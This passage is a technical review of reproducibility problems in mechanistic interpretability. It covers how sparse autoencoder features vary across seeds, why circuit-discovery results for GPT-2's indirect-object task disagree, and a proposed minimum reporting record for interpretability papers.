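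Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable features mattered more than the unstable ones. They removed random groups of features from each set, choosing four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable features were mostly rare and responded to things like word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

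In the original GPT-2 study, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all features. The two studies seem to conflict because Delisle and Tan found that the most important features were the least reproducible, but that reversal affects mainly the very top of the ranking, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared large groups.

Massive activations may also have affected the later measurements less. Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled their inputs by the mean and standard deviation of an initial sample of activations, and their SAEs explained 89% of the variance. That is close to the 86% that Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs explained outside the first component, and well below the 99.6% that those SAEs explained overall.

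Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Two SAEs can divide the same region into different features without either being wrong, just as two different pairs of axes can describe every point on the same map.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can happen without any flaw in the data. They built artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 pointing in varied directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring. Crowding features into one region is therefore enough to make them unstable, though it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

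The average amount of sharing differs a lot between the studies:

| Study | Model and location | Features | Directions that must match | Average sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2, residual stream | 3,072 | Decoder | 47% |
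| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% |

The two GPT-2 studies use neighbouring layers and nearly the same matching rule. Dictionary size is unlikely to explain the difference between them, because Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. The amount of training data is a more plausible explanation. Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion and found, as Paulo and Belrose did, that longer training makes SAEs agree more. But even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features almost never recurred.

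Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the resulting features were stable across seeds, but automatic descriptions of them could still get high scores.

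## Circuits for one task under thousands of defensible settings

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two settings at a time. Mahale studied circuits instead of SAEs, changed seven settings together, and turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model does its task. Most pairs of runs led to different statements, even though the model, the task and the software stayed the same.

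### Names that fit in one token

The task was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, 26 attention heads solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Some heads detect the second "John", others steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output.

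The tokenizer helped determine the dataset, because the 15 prompt templates were filled only with names, places and objects that are single tokens for GPT-2. An analyst can then score an answer by subtracting the model's logit (its raw score for a token) for "John" from its logit for "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model, gives the single-token answer as one reason for choosing this task.

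Single tokens also keep the corrupted prompts the same length as the originals. A corrupted prompt puts three unrelated names into the same template, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The analyst replaces a head's output at each position with its output, or average output, at the same position in corrupted prompts. If "Naomi" were two tokens, every later token would shift by one position, and the replacement for "gave" would come from the end of a name. The published circuit therefore covers only names that are single tokens in GPT-2. With a name of several tokens, the model would also have to produce the remaining tokens.

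### One circuit with many scores

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains after the analyst ablates everything outside the circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported 87%, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recalculated this score with other reasonable settings, and some of the results were above 100% or below 0%.

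Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 for the full model, and 3 and 1 for the circuit. Averaging the differences first, as the original study did, gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

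Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer built from a known program, in which one connection carries only information about position. Replacing the connection's values with those from another prompt preserves that information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros destroys it, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things. For the Mary and John prompt, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, while using averages over similar prompts leaves that part of the prediction in place.

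The same disagreement occurs in newer models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they contain information about any particular capital.

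### Seven choices and 15,840 specifications

Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two competent analysts with the same model and software should be able to file compatible statements. Every option in the grid came from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
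| Objective used to find the circuit | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for the five ablation methods that use one |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

This makes 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed on the software library's standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

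A fixed program, not a language model, converted each circuit into a claim with two parts: whether early, middle or late layers dominate, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all claims. If three analysts say "early" and two say "late", six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so F = 1 − (3 · 2 + 2 · 1)/(5 · 4) = 0.6.

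Across the 7,561 specifications, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the specifications, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. Mahale stresses that these two claims contradict each other about where the behaviour is located. The median overlap between two circuits, measured as the edges (connections) they share divided by all the edges in either one, was only 4%.

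### Ten edges and ten thousand edges

Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, and 60% of them are one of those two sizes. A 10-edge circuit can lie inside a 10,000-edge circuit and still have an overlap of only 0.1%. Given the sizes Mahale reports, about 47% of all pairs could not overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit always contained the smaller one. The median overlap is therefore weak evidence that the methods disagree about which edges matter.

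Circuit size also partly explains the contradiction between claims about early and late layers. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim, which, judging by the counts, was "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 87% of the cases of that claim. The few strongest connections may well be in late layers, since the main name mover heads are in layers 9 and 10 (of 12, counting from 0), with most of the thousands of weaker connections in early layers. Both claims would then be true of the circuits they describe, but a regulator who received only one of them would be misled.

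Mahale checked for this by removing size from the claim and comparing only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%. With the size label left in the claim, it was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain real information, but the comparison looks different at each size:

| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
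|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Large random circuits agree only because they involve all 156 of the model's heads and MLP layers, so only one claim is possible. The largest discovered circuits also agree completely, which lowers the average flip rate. Among discovered circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at every size. An analyst would want these smaller circuits, because a list of 10,000 edges explains very little.

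### Fixing one choice at a time

Requiring all analysts to make the same choice helps less than one might hope:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but the threshold discarded far more specifications for some metrics than for others, which complicates this result. It removed only 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model loses without the circuit, but between 63% and 78% for each of the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications and about 77% of the pairs that share a metric, so the 59.4% mostly reflects disagreement among analysts who all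 use comprehensiveness.

We can't conclude from this table that the seed is harmless, even though it appears to be. Two analysts who use the same prompts can still disagree because of the other six choices, so fixing the prompts barely changes the total disagreement. Measuring the effect of the prompts requires varying only the prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the circuit search for three tasks, including indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They ran the search on each of 100 new samples drawn with replacement from the original prompts. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 80%.

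To find the cause, they measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. An edge's effect varied between prompts, often with a standard deviation of about half its mean. This calculation is slow, so most discovery methods estimate the effects from gradients instead. With one common gradient method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Small changes in these scores then change which edges are kept, producing a different circuit.

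When circuits are small, low overlap can exaggerate their instability. In one set of comparisons on the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits for indirect object identification had 3 to 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 71%, below the 80% that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. A larger sample of prompts can reduce instability but not non-identifiability.

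### The filability criterion

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file. Let π* be the share of specifications that give the most common claim, and let α be the share of disagreement a regulator would tolerate. The claim is filable if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of specifications must agree on a claim. The most common claim had 41.1% agreement, so it fails even at a tolerance of 20%, which requires 80%. Mahale also tried simpler statements. One of these, for people affected by an automated decision, has only two possible versions, and 72.9% of specifications agreed on the more common one, still below 80%.

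Under the proposed protocol, whoever files a claim must list every defensible option with a citation, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report how many specifications produced no circuit. A regulator doesn't have to decide which option is correct. But a claim can meet the agreement criterion and still be false, and the result depends on which options the filer lists. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a general objection by Del Giudice and Gangestad that most multiverse analyses don't show that their alternatives are non-arbitrary.

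Mahale's use of published options addresses part of that objection, but not Miller and colleagues' point that researchers using different ablation methods can be answering different questions. If one analyst studies how GPT-2 comes to output a name and another studies how it selects between two names, they should find different circuits. Some of the 73.2% may be disagreement of this kind.

The design of the program that produces the claims is also a judgement call. Mahale fixed it before the main run and later tried ten alternatives. Moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed left the flip rate between 70% and 77%, but dropping the size label lowered it to 57.3%. Mahale also calls the measured rate a lower bound because the software doesn't offer optimal ablation, but this doesn't follow, since the rate would fall if new specifications usually gave the most common claim.

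These results all come from one small model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

Two circuits can look different but perform the same function. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing the words in the prompts but not the task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C again, and the model has to produce D. Induction heads perform this kind of copying.

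They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pile and added a control group that mixes the bands in their natural proportions. Tokenization again limited the choice of words, because only lowercase words that are single tokens for Pythia qualified. Each band had the same mix of word lengths. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

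Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, and two from the same band by 38.5%, so most of the difference came from repeating the search with new prompts. In the other models, the gap was 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands, where accuracy averaged only 2 to 3 points lower than on the circuit's own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered practically all of a circuit's accuracy. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands worked almost as well as swapping them within a band. Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences between circuits "phantom specialization".

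One of the paper's headline results, that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81–97% as much as they help their own band, is less informative than it sounds. The paper defines these edges as ones found in only one condition, but adding them closes the entire gap between the edges common to all conditions and the complete circuit. The experiment therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges. Other bands share many of these, so it is not surprising that adding them helps those bands too.

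In Pythia-1.4B, circuits also transferred better from rare words to common words than in the other direction. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while those from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. The asymmetry mostly reversed in a second task, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are", but circuits still transferred well between bands.

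A control experiment shows that the method can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. The parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

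These results depend on which connections are kept when a circuit is tested, a choice that papers can easily leave unclear. Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges, whereas many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. For the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, keeping every outgoing connection raised the measured accuracy by 85 percentage points.

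### Why several circuits can work

Redundancy is a likely reason for these results. GPT-2 has backup name mover heads that take over when an analyst ablates the main ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance the model loses without each group. The backups scored 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14, because the backups compensated for the missing main heads. When the researchers prevented this by holding some later components at their normal values, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A method that tests heads separately can therefore rank the backups above the main heads in the circuit that Mahale studied.

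Yavuz found something similar among neurons in three models with one to two billion parameters. For 28 two-step questions, replacing the activations of a group of 12 selected neurons changed which answer the model preferred. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For 17 of the questions, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preference by itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown in small networks that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

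A circuit's edges can also vary without affecting what an analyst does with the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from two different samples of examples and used them to steer the model. The edges overlapped by 58–77%, but the steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90–0.97, because averaging over many features hides changes in individual edges.

Some structural differences do go along with differences in performance. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) found that addition circuits in Gemma 2 2B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, fall into groups according to how many digits the two numbers have, and that the model's accuracy also changes between those groups.

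### Agreement on individual prompts

Mahale replies to Makou and colleagues that the circuits in the grid behave differently, so they are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Mahale corrected for chance agreement with Cohen's κ, as Fu and colleagues did for their number probes, and got 0.015. At that value, knowing which prompts one circuit gets right is almost no help in predicting which ones another gets right.

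However, many of these circuits barely do the task. The least accurate size group averaged 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Two circuits with chance-level accuracy will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the full model uses. By contrast, the circuits Makou and colleagues compared in models above 70 million parameters all kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

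The κ was also below 0.05 for Mahale's more accurate circuits, some of which averaged 95% accuracy. That is better evidence for the reply, but the same correction for chance would probably affect Makou and colleagues' figures. They report that pairs of circuits agree on 78–93% of prompts. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they agree on 92%. Average accuracies in Makou and colleagues' four larger models range from 88% to 96%, so the reported agreement is about what we would expect by chance. Their argument therefore has to depend on the transfer tests and activation swaps, which Mahale did not run.

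κ may be low even when two specifications yield the same circuit, because the ablation method and the corrupted prompts affect which prompts a circuit gets wrong. Mahale's comparison needs a baseline κ from testing one circuit under two specifications.

To settle the question, researchers could take the circuits in Mahale's grid that perform the task well, group them by size, and test each one under the ablation methods and corrupted prompts that produced the others. If circuits described as "early" and "late" both kept working, and the edges they share recovered most of their accuracy, Makou and colleagues' explanation would extend to changes of method. If each circuit worked only under the settings that produced it, the settings would define different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argue. If the circuits worked under all the settings but shared no set of edges sufficient for the task,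 the model would probably have several ways to compute the same answer.

Even the first outcome would not make the original claims filable, because "early layers" and "late layers" would still be incompatible descriptions of the same computation. An analyst could instead describe only the shared edges and calculate π* for that description. The 7,561 specifications produce only 3,218 distinct circuits, so the experiment would mostly require new tests of circuits that Mahale has already found.

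## What a paper would need to report

Mahale openly chose the seven settings in the circuit study and varied all of them. Readers of most papers have to work out which settings the researchers used. The best count of how often papers report these details comes from research on numerical reasoning.

### How often papers mention number tokens

Baeumel and colleagues combined their experiment on digits with a survey. They collected papers with "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic" in the title from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of four large conferences on language processing. They kept the 120 that give language models numerical problems and whose results could plausibly change with a different tokenizer. Then they searched each text for "token", read every match, and checked the models' public vocabulary files to see whether numbers with several digits have their own tokens.

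| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions how its models tokenize numbers | 11 |
| Doesn't mention it, and compares models that use digit tokens with models that use longer number tokens | 83 |
| Doesn't mention it, and tests only one of the two types | 20 |
| Doesn't mention it, and uses a model whose tokenizer isn't public | 6 |

Even among the 11, only three compare the two types of model and discuss what the difference means for the comparison.

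The 83 comparisons aren't necessarily wrong. Baeumel and colleagues say that the effect may be very small in some of them and that they can't estimate it. Their title search misses relevant papers whose titles don't match, and they sorted the papers by hand, leaving out borderline cases. The two types are also coarse. GPT-2 and Llama 3 are the same type, although Llama 3 has single tokens for some three-digit numbers that GPT-2 splits.

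Most of the 120 papers introduce benchmarks, data sets or training methods, so the 9% that mention tokenization is not an estimate of how often interpretability papers do.

Readers can sometimes recover details that a paper leaves out. Baeumel and colleagues used model names and public files to classify 103 of the 109 papers that don't mention number tokens. But readers can't look up settings that exist only in the researchers' code, or whether the researchers considered tokenization before they attributed a difference in scores to reasoning ability.

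There is no comparable count for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 SAE studies but didn't count how many omit a setting. They marked details they didn't extract as "unassessed", and warn that the study may still have reported them.

The survey describes two papers that contradict themselves. One, which compares ways of steering a model's output language, gives a strength of 5 for the chosen SAE setting in one place but reports the SAE method's best result at a strength of 15 in another. The other names its model as Llama 3 8B in the methods and Llama 3.1 8B in a results table. A count of papers that disclose these settings would include both, although readers can't tell which value is right.

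### Disclosure, code and configuration files

Fuller disclosure is the easiest remedy. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites MIAME as a precedent from biology. Published in 2001, MIAME lists the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. In interpretability, one more line in Bloom's release post, giving the context length of 128 tokens, could have saved Bloom and Marks from searching for a bug that didn't exist.

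But such lists tend to grow. Lamsiyah and colleagues would also have SAE comparisons record the lengths of the decoder directions, for example. A feature contributes its strength z multiplied by its direction d, and for any positive number c

z · d = (z/c) · (c · d)

Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving the feature's strengths leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but setting the feature to a strength of 5 then changes the activation by twice as much. A steering study should therefore report the lengths of its feature directions. This is much less necessary in a study that never edits a feature.

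Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar point about control experiments: researchers should choose them to suit the claim at hand, not work through one checklist for every claim. Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist could make a study look more rigorous than it is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, start from the principle that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. They also favor principles that researchers return to as the evidence changes, rather than a static list.

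Released code and configuration files can settle contradictions like the two above, because they record the instructions a program was given. A file the program saves automatically with each result is more reliable than a methods section written months later. Code alone is less useful because it may show which settings were possible but not which ones produced a particular figure, and default values can change between versions.

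None of these forms of disclosure shows whether a choice mattered. For that, someone has to try an alternative.

### Fixed settings and varied settings

Shared benchmarks remove some choices by giving everyone the same test. SAEBench provides one for sparse autoencoders, and MIB for interpretability methods more broadly. If Bloom and Marks had used the same benchmark, they would have got the same score from the start.

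But it could have been the wrong score. A benchmark with 128-token inputs would have given both of them Bloom's good results and hidden the failure on longer text. A ranking by explained variance would also have overrated Delisle and Tan's Qwen2.5 7B SAE. All the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope release shared a seed, and that common setting probably did mislead people.

A standard setting makes results comparable, but if the setting is flawed, comparing the results won't reveal the flaw because they all share it. A benchmark can reduce this risk by testing at least two values of each setting that has caused problems, such as a short and a long input length.

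Multiverse reporting varies as many choices as possible. It works very well when the alternatives are easy to run, as they were in the religiosity study. Mahale's filability criterion adds a rule for how much agreement a claim needs.

For SAEs, the compute needed rises quickly with the number of training choices, because each combination needs a new SAE. Five choices with three options each would require 243 SAEs. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train even one copy of their largest GPT-4 SAE to convergence. Choices made after training take much less compute to vary, because researchers can score the same SAE on several input lengths, with and without the first token, and on original or rescaled activations. Many projects that can't run a full multiverse of training choices could still run one of scoring choices.

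Pooling the results of different methods can also hide why they disagree. Hu and colleagues describe an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but when researchers destroy the region permanently, the birds recover their song. The results differ because sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream of the region. We would learn very little about what the region does by averaging the two results.

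### Agreement between runs as a score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want SAE papers to report routinely how well two training runs agree. Their score pairs features one to one, as Paulo and Belrose did, and averages the similarity of the pairs:

score = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum runs over the n pairs, and the maximum is over all possible ways of pairing the features. Suppose a₁ has a similarity of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.2 with b₂, while a₂ has a similarity of 0.8 with b₁ and 0.6 with b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The other pairing gives 0.5, so the score is 0.75, even though a₂ is more similar to b₁ than to b₂.

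For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the score was about 0.80. It depended strongly on how often a feature was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paired features with similar directions usually had similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the automatic descriptions of paired features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, had an average rating of 8.3. Pairs with the least similar directions averaged 1.7.

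This is useful information that a reconstruction score doesn't contain, and getting it takes one extra training run. But the 0.80 is probably higher than most users would get, because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the ones with the highest agreement.

SAEs can agree poorly with each other even when they match the true features well. In one simulation, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from 80 known ones. The SAEs' similarity to the true features was 0.95, but their similarity to each other, measured with the same formula, was only 0.77. Because the SAEs had twice as many features as they needed, different runs could represent the same true feature with different, almost equally good candidates.

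Two SAEs trained on the Pile might agree very well even though both lack a clear refusal feature, so good agreement doesn't show that they are right. Average agreement can also hide low agreement on the features that matter most. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs had 3,072 features, so their 50 most important ones could change the average by at most 0.016. A paper that interprets ten features should therefore report the agreement for those ten as well as for the whole dictionary.

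Song and colleagues accept that a single run can be valuable for early exploration, but they want measured stability for claims about causes or safety. That distinction seems reasonable, because a second run is a minor burden compared with the risk of acting on a feature that it wouldn't find.

### Reviewing after publication

Full reporting would not resolve every disagreement. Lan and colleagues open with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study helped readers more than longer methods sections would have, because it found that both studies were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

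Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticism of published work, and can add to them at any time. Other pages would collect proposed guidelines with the evidence for and against each one. The platform would also record which assumptions a claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if someone refuted one of them. AI agents would trace these dependencies and rerun code, and people would check the agents' work.

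The comments under Bloom's post are a good example of what such reviewing can do. They also illustrate the problem Lan and colleagues want to solve, because anyone who reads only the model card will miss the explanation Riggs found.

Checking other people's results takes time, and Lan and colleagues admit that it earns little prestige and that their platform doesn't have users yet. They hope that public reviewing records and credit for small contributions will attract some, but they haven't tested this. They also suggest scoring each claim's probability with weighted logical rules, but someone must choose the rules, and different reasonable choices could give different scores.

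### When a working result is enough

Practical claims about a method that already works don't need most of this reporting, but researchers still have to define "works" and check that their tests resemble real use, as Lan and colleagues argue. A company that uses an SAE feature to flag medical documents needs to know the feature's error rate on documents like its own, including long ones, but not whether another seed would have produced the same feature.

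A successful edit is much weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a model whose activation has three entries and whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. Only the third entry causes this difference. The first entry also differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero for both.

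Suppose an analyst copies the part of A's activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output rises from 0 to 1, matching A's. The edit works through the second entry, which plays no part in the model's normal response to either input. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to change the output, but a researcher would be wrong to present the direction as the model's mechanism, however reliably the edit changes the output.

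### A minimum record

The record below is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard. It is for papers that make claims about a model's internal workings. To keep it short, it includes a field only if a published case shows that the choice recorded there can change a result or what the result means.

| Field | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and special tokens | The tokenizer, how it splits the strings under study, and any special tokens it adds | Dropping the first position removes most of the massive-activation problem in Llama 3.1 8B only if the input has a BOS token |
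| Model version and deduplication | The exact checkpoint, and whether its developers removed duplicates from its training text | Pythia's deduplicated models trained on nearly half of their text twice |
| SAE training text | The collection, deduplication, formatting and number of tokens | An SAE trained on chat logs had a clear refusal feature, and one trained on the Pile did not |
| Context length | The length in training and in testing | One GPT-2 SAE gave a cross-entropy of 3.33 on 128-token inputs and 6.45 on inputs of any length |
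| Excluded positions and norm cutoffs | Every token left out, and the exact cutoff | Qwen Scope's unstated cutoff determines whether the usual score at layer 30 is misleading |
| Centering and scaling | Each operation, and whether the error is scored before or after it | For one OpenAI SAE, the usual score understated the error outside the first component elevenfold on the original activations and hardly at all on normalized ones |
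| Prompt filters | Which words, numbers or prompts the researchers left out, and why | Training on sums with single-token answers made pre-training seem crucial for periodic number features |
| Ablation and metric | The replacement value, the positions affected, and how the score is calculated and averaged | Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero weakened its answers about capitals, but inserting their values from similar questions had almost no effect |

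Not every field applies to every paper. In a circuit study without an SAE, researchers can write "not applicable" for the SAE text. Researchers who removed no tokens can write "none", so that readers don't have to guess whether any were removed. Those who use a public SAE may have to write "unknown", which at least shows readers that the information is missing.

The record doesn't include the seed's value, which is of little use to a reader unless several SAEs share the same seed, as in Gemma Scope. The number of runs and how well they agree are more informative, and belong in the sensitivity test described next.

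We can use the rule for adding fields to remove them too. Training length was decisive for GPT-2's SAEs but had only a mild effect on reconstruction in the Llama Scope SAEs. If tests of other current models also found only mild effects, including on cross-entropy, the record might no longer need to include training length.

### A short sensitivity test

A record of the settings doesn't show how the results would change under different ones. Each paper should therefore also vary the two or three choices most likely to change its main conclusion, and report whether each conclusion still held.

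Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives an example in a single footnote. Trott studied attention heads that look at the preceding token, in several seeds of four Pythia models. For a text of n tokens, each head's score was

(1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. Heads with high scores emerged at about the same point in training in all the models, after roughly 1,000 steps. Their positions in the network were less consistent.

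Trott then tried another reasonable score, the ratio of a head's attention to the preceding token to its attention to the current one. The conclusions about when the heads emerge stayed the same, but the conclusions about their positions changed. The paper reports this in two sentences, so readers can see which findings depend on the metric.

The best choices to vary depend on the claim. A study of numbers could add a model that tokenizes them differently. A circuit study could draw a new sample of prompts and change the ablation method. For an SAE, trying a different test length takes almost no extra work, and trying a second seed requires another training run. If the paper claims that a concept is missing from the model, the researchers should also try an SAE trained on text in which that concept is common.

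Researchers could pick alternatives that they expect to be harmless. Choosing them before seeing the results would help, as would letting a reviewer choose one. A short test can also miss choices that matter only in combination. For example, the L1 penalty that worked well in one of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments failed badly in another that also clipped gradients. A multiverse analysis would be more likely to find such a case, but it would take much more work.

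### The record for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs

Gao and colleagues describe their work in far more detail than most papers do, which makes it a fair test of the record. This is how it looks for their GPT-2 small SAEs:

| Field | In the paper | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and special tokens | Implied by the choice of GPT-2 small | Whether each input starts with a special token |
| Model version and deduplication | GPT-2 small | Whether the model's training text was deduplicated |
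| SAE training text | Token counts for the comparison SAEs, and fitted curves for the TopK ones | The name of the text, and whether it was deduplicated |
| Context length | 64 tokens in all experiments | Nothing |
| Excluded positions and norm cutoffs | No explicit statement, but the first position was apparently included, because the SAEs have features for it | Whether any other tokens were excluded, and whether there was a cutoff |
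| Centering and scaling | Subtract the mean of each activation's entries, rescale to length one, and score the error afterwards | Nothing, although one reported number doesn't fit |
| Prompt filters | Not applicable to SAE training | Not applicable |
| Ablation and metric | Normalized squared error, the rise in cross-entropy, and the effects of removing features one at a time | The value that replaces a removed feature, presumably zero |

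The paper has these omissions even though it reports other settings in detail. The appendix gives the batch size (131,072 tokens) and an optimizer constant (6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments). It also reports that SAEs trained with different batch sizes reached the same error once the other settings were right. That is a useful sensitivity test, but the paper doesn't name the training text or test another one.

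Repetition in the training text could also matter here. The ReLU SAEs that Gao and colleagues used for comparison trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, and two other types trained for six. These SAEs trained on every passage several times, and more often on any passages duplicated within the text.

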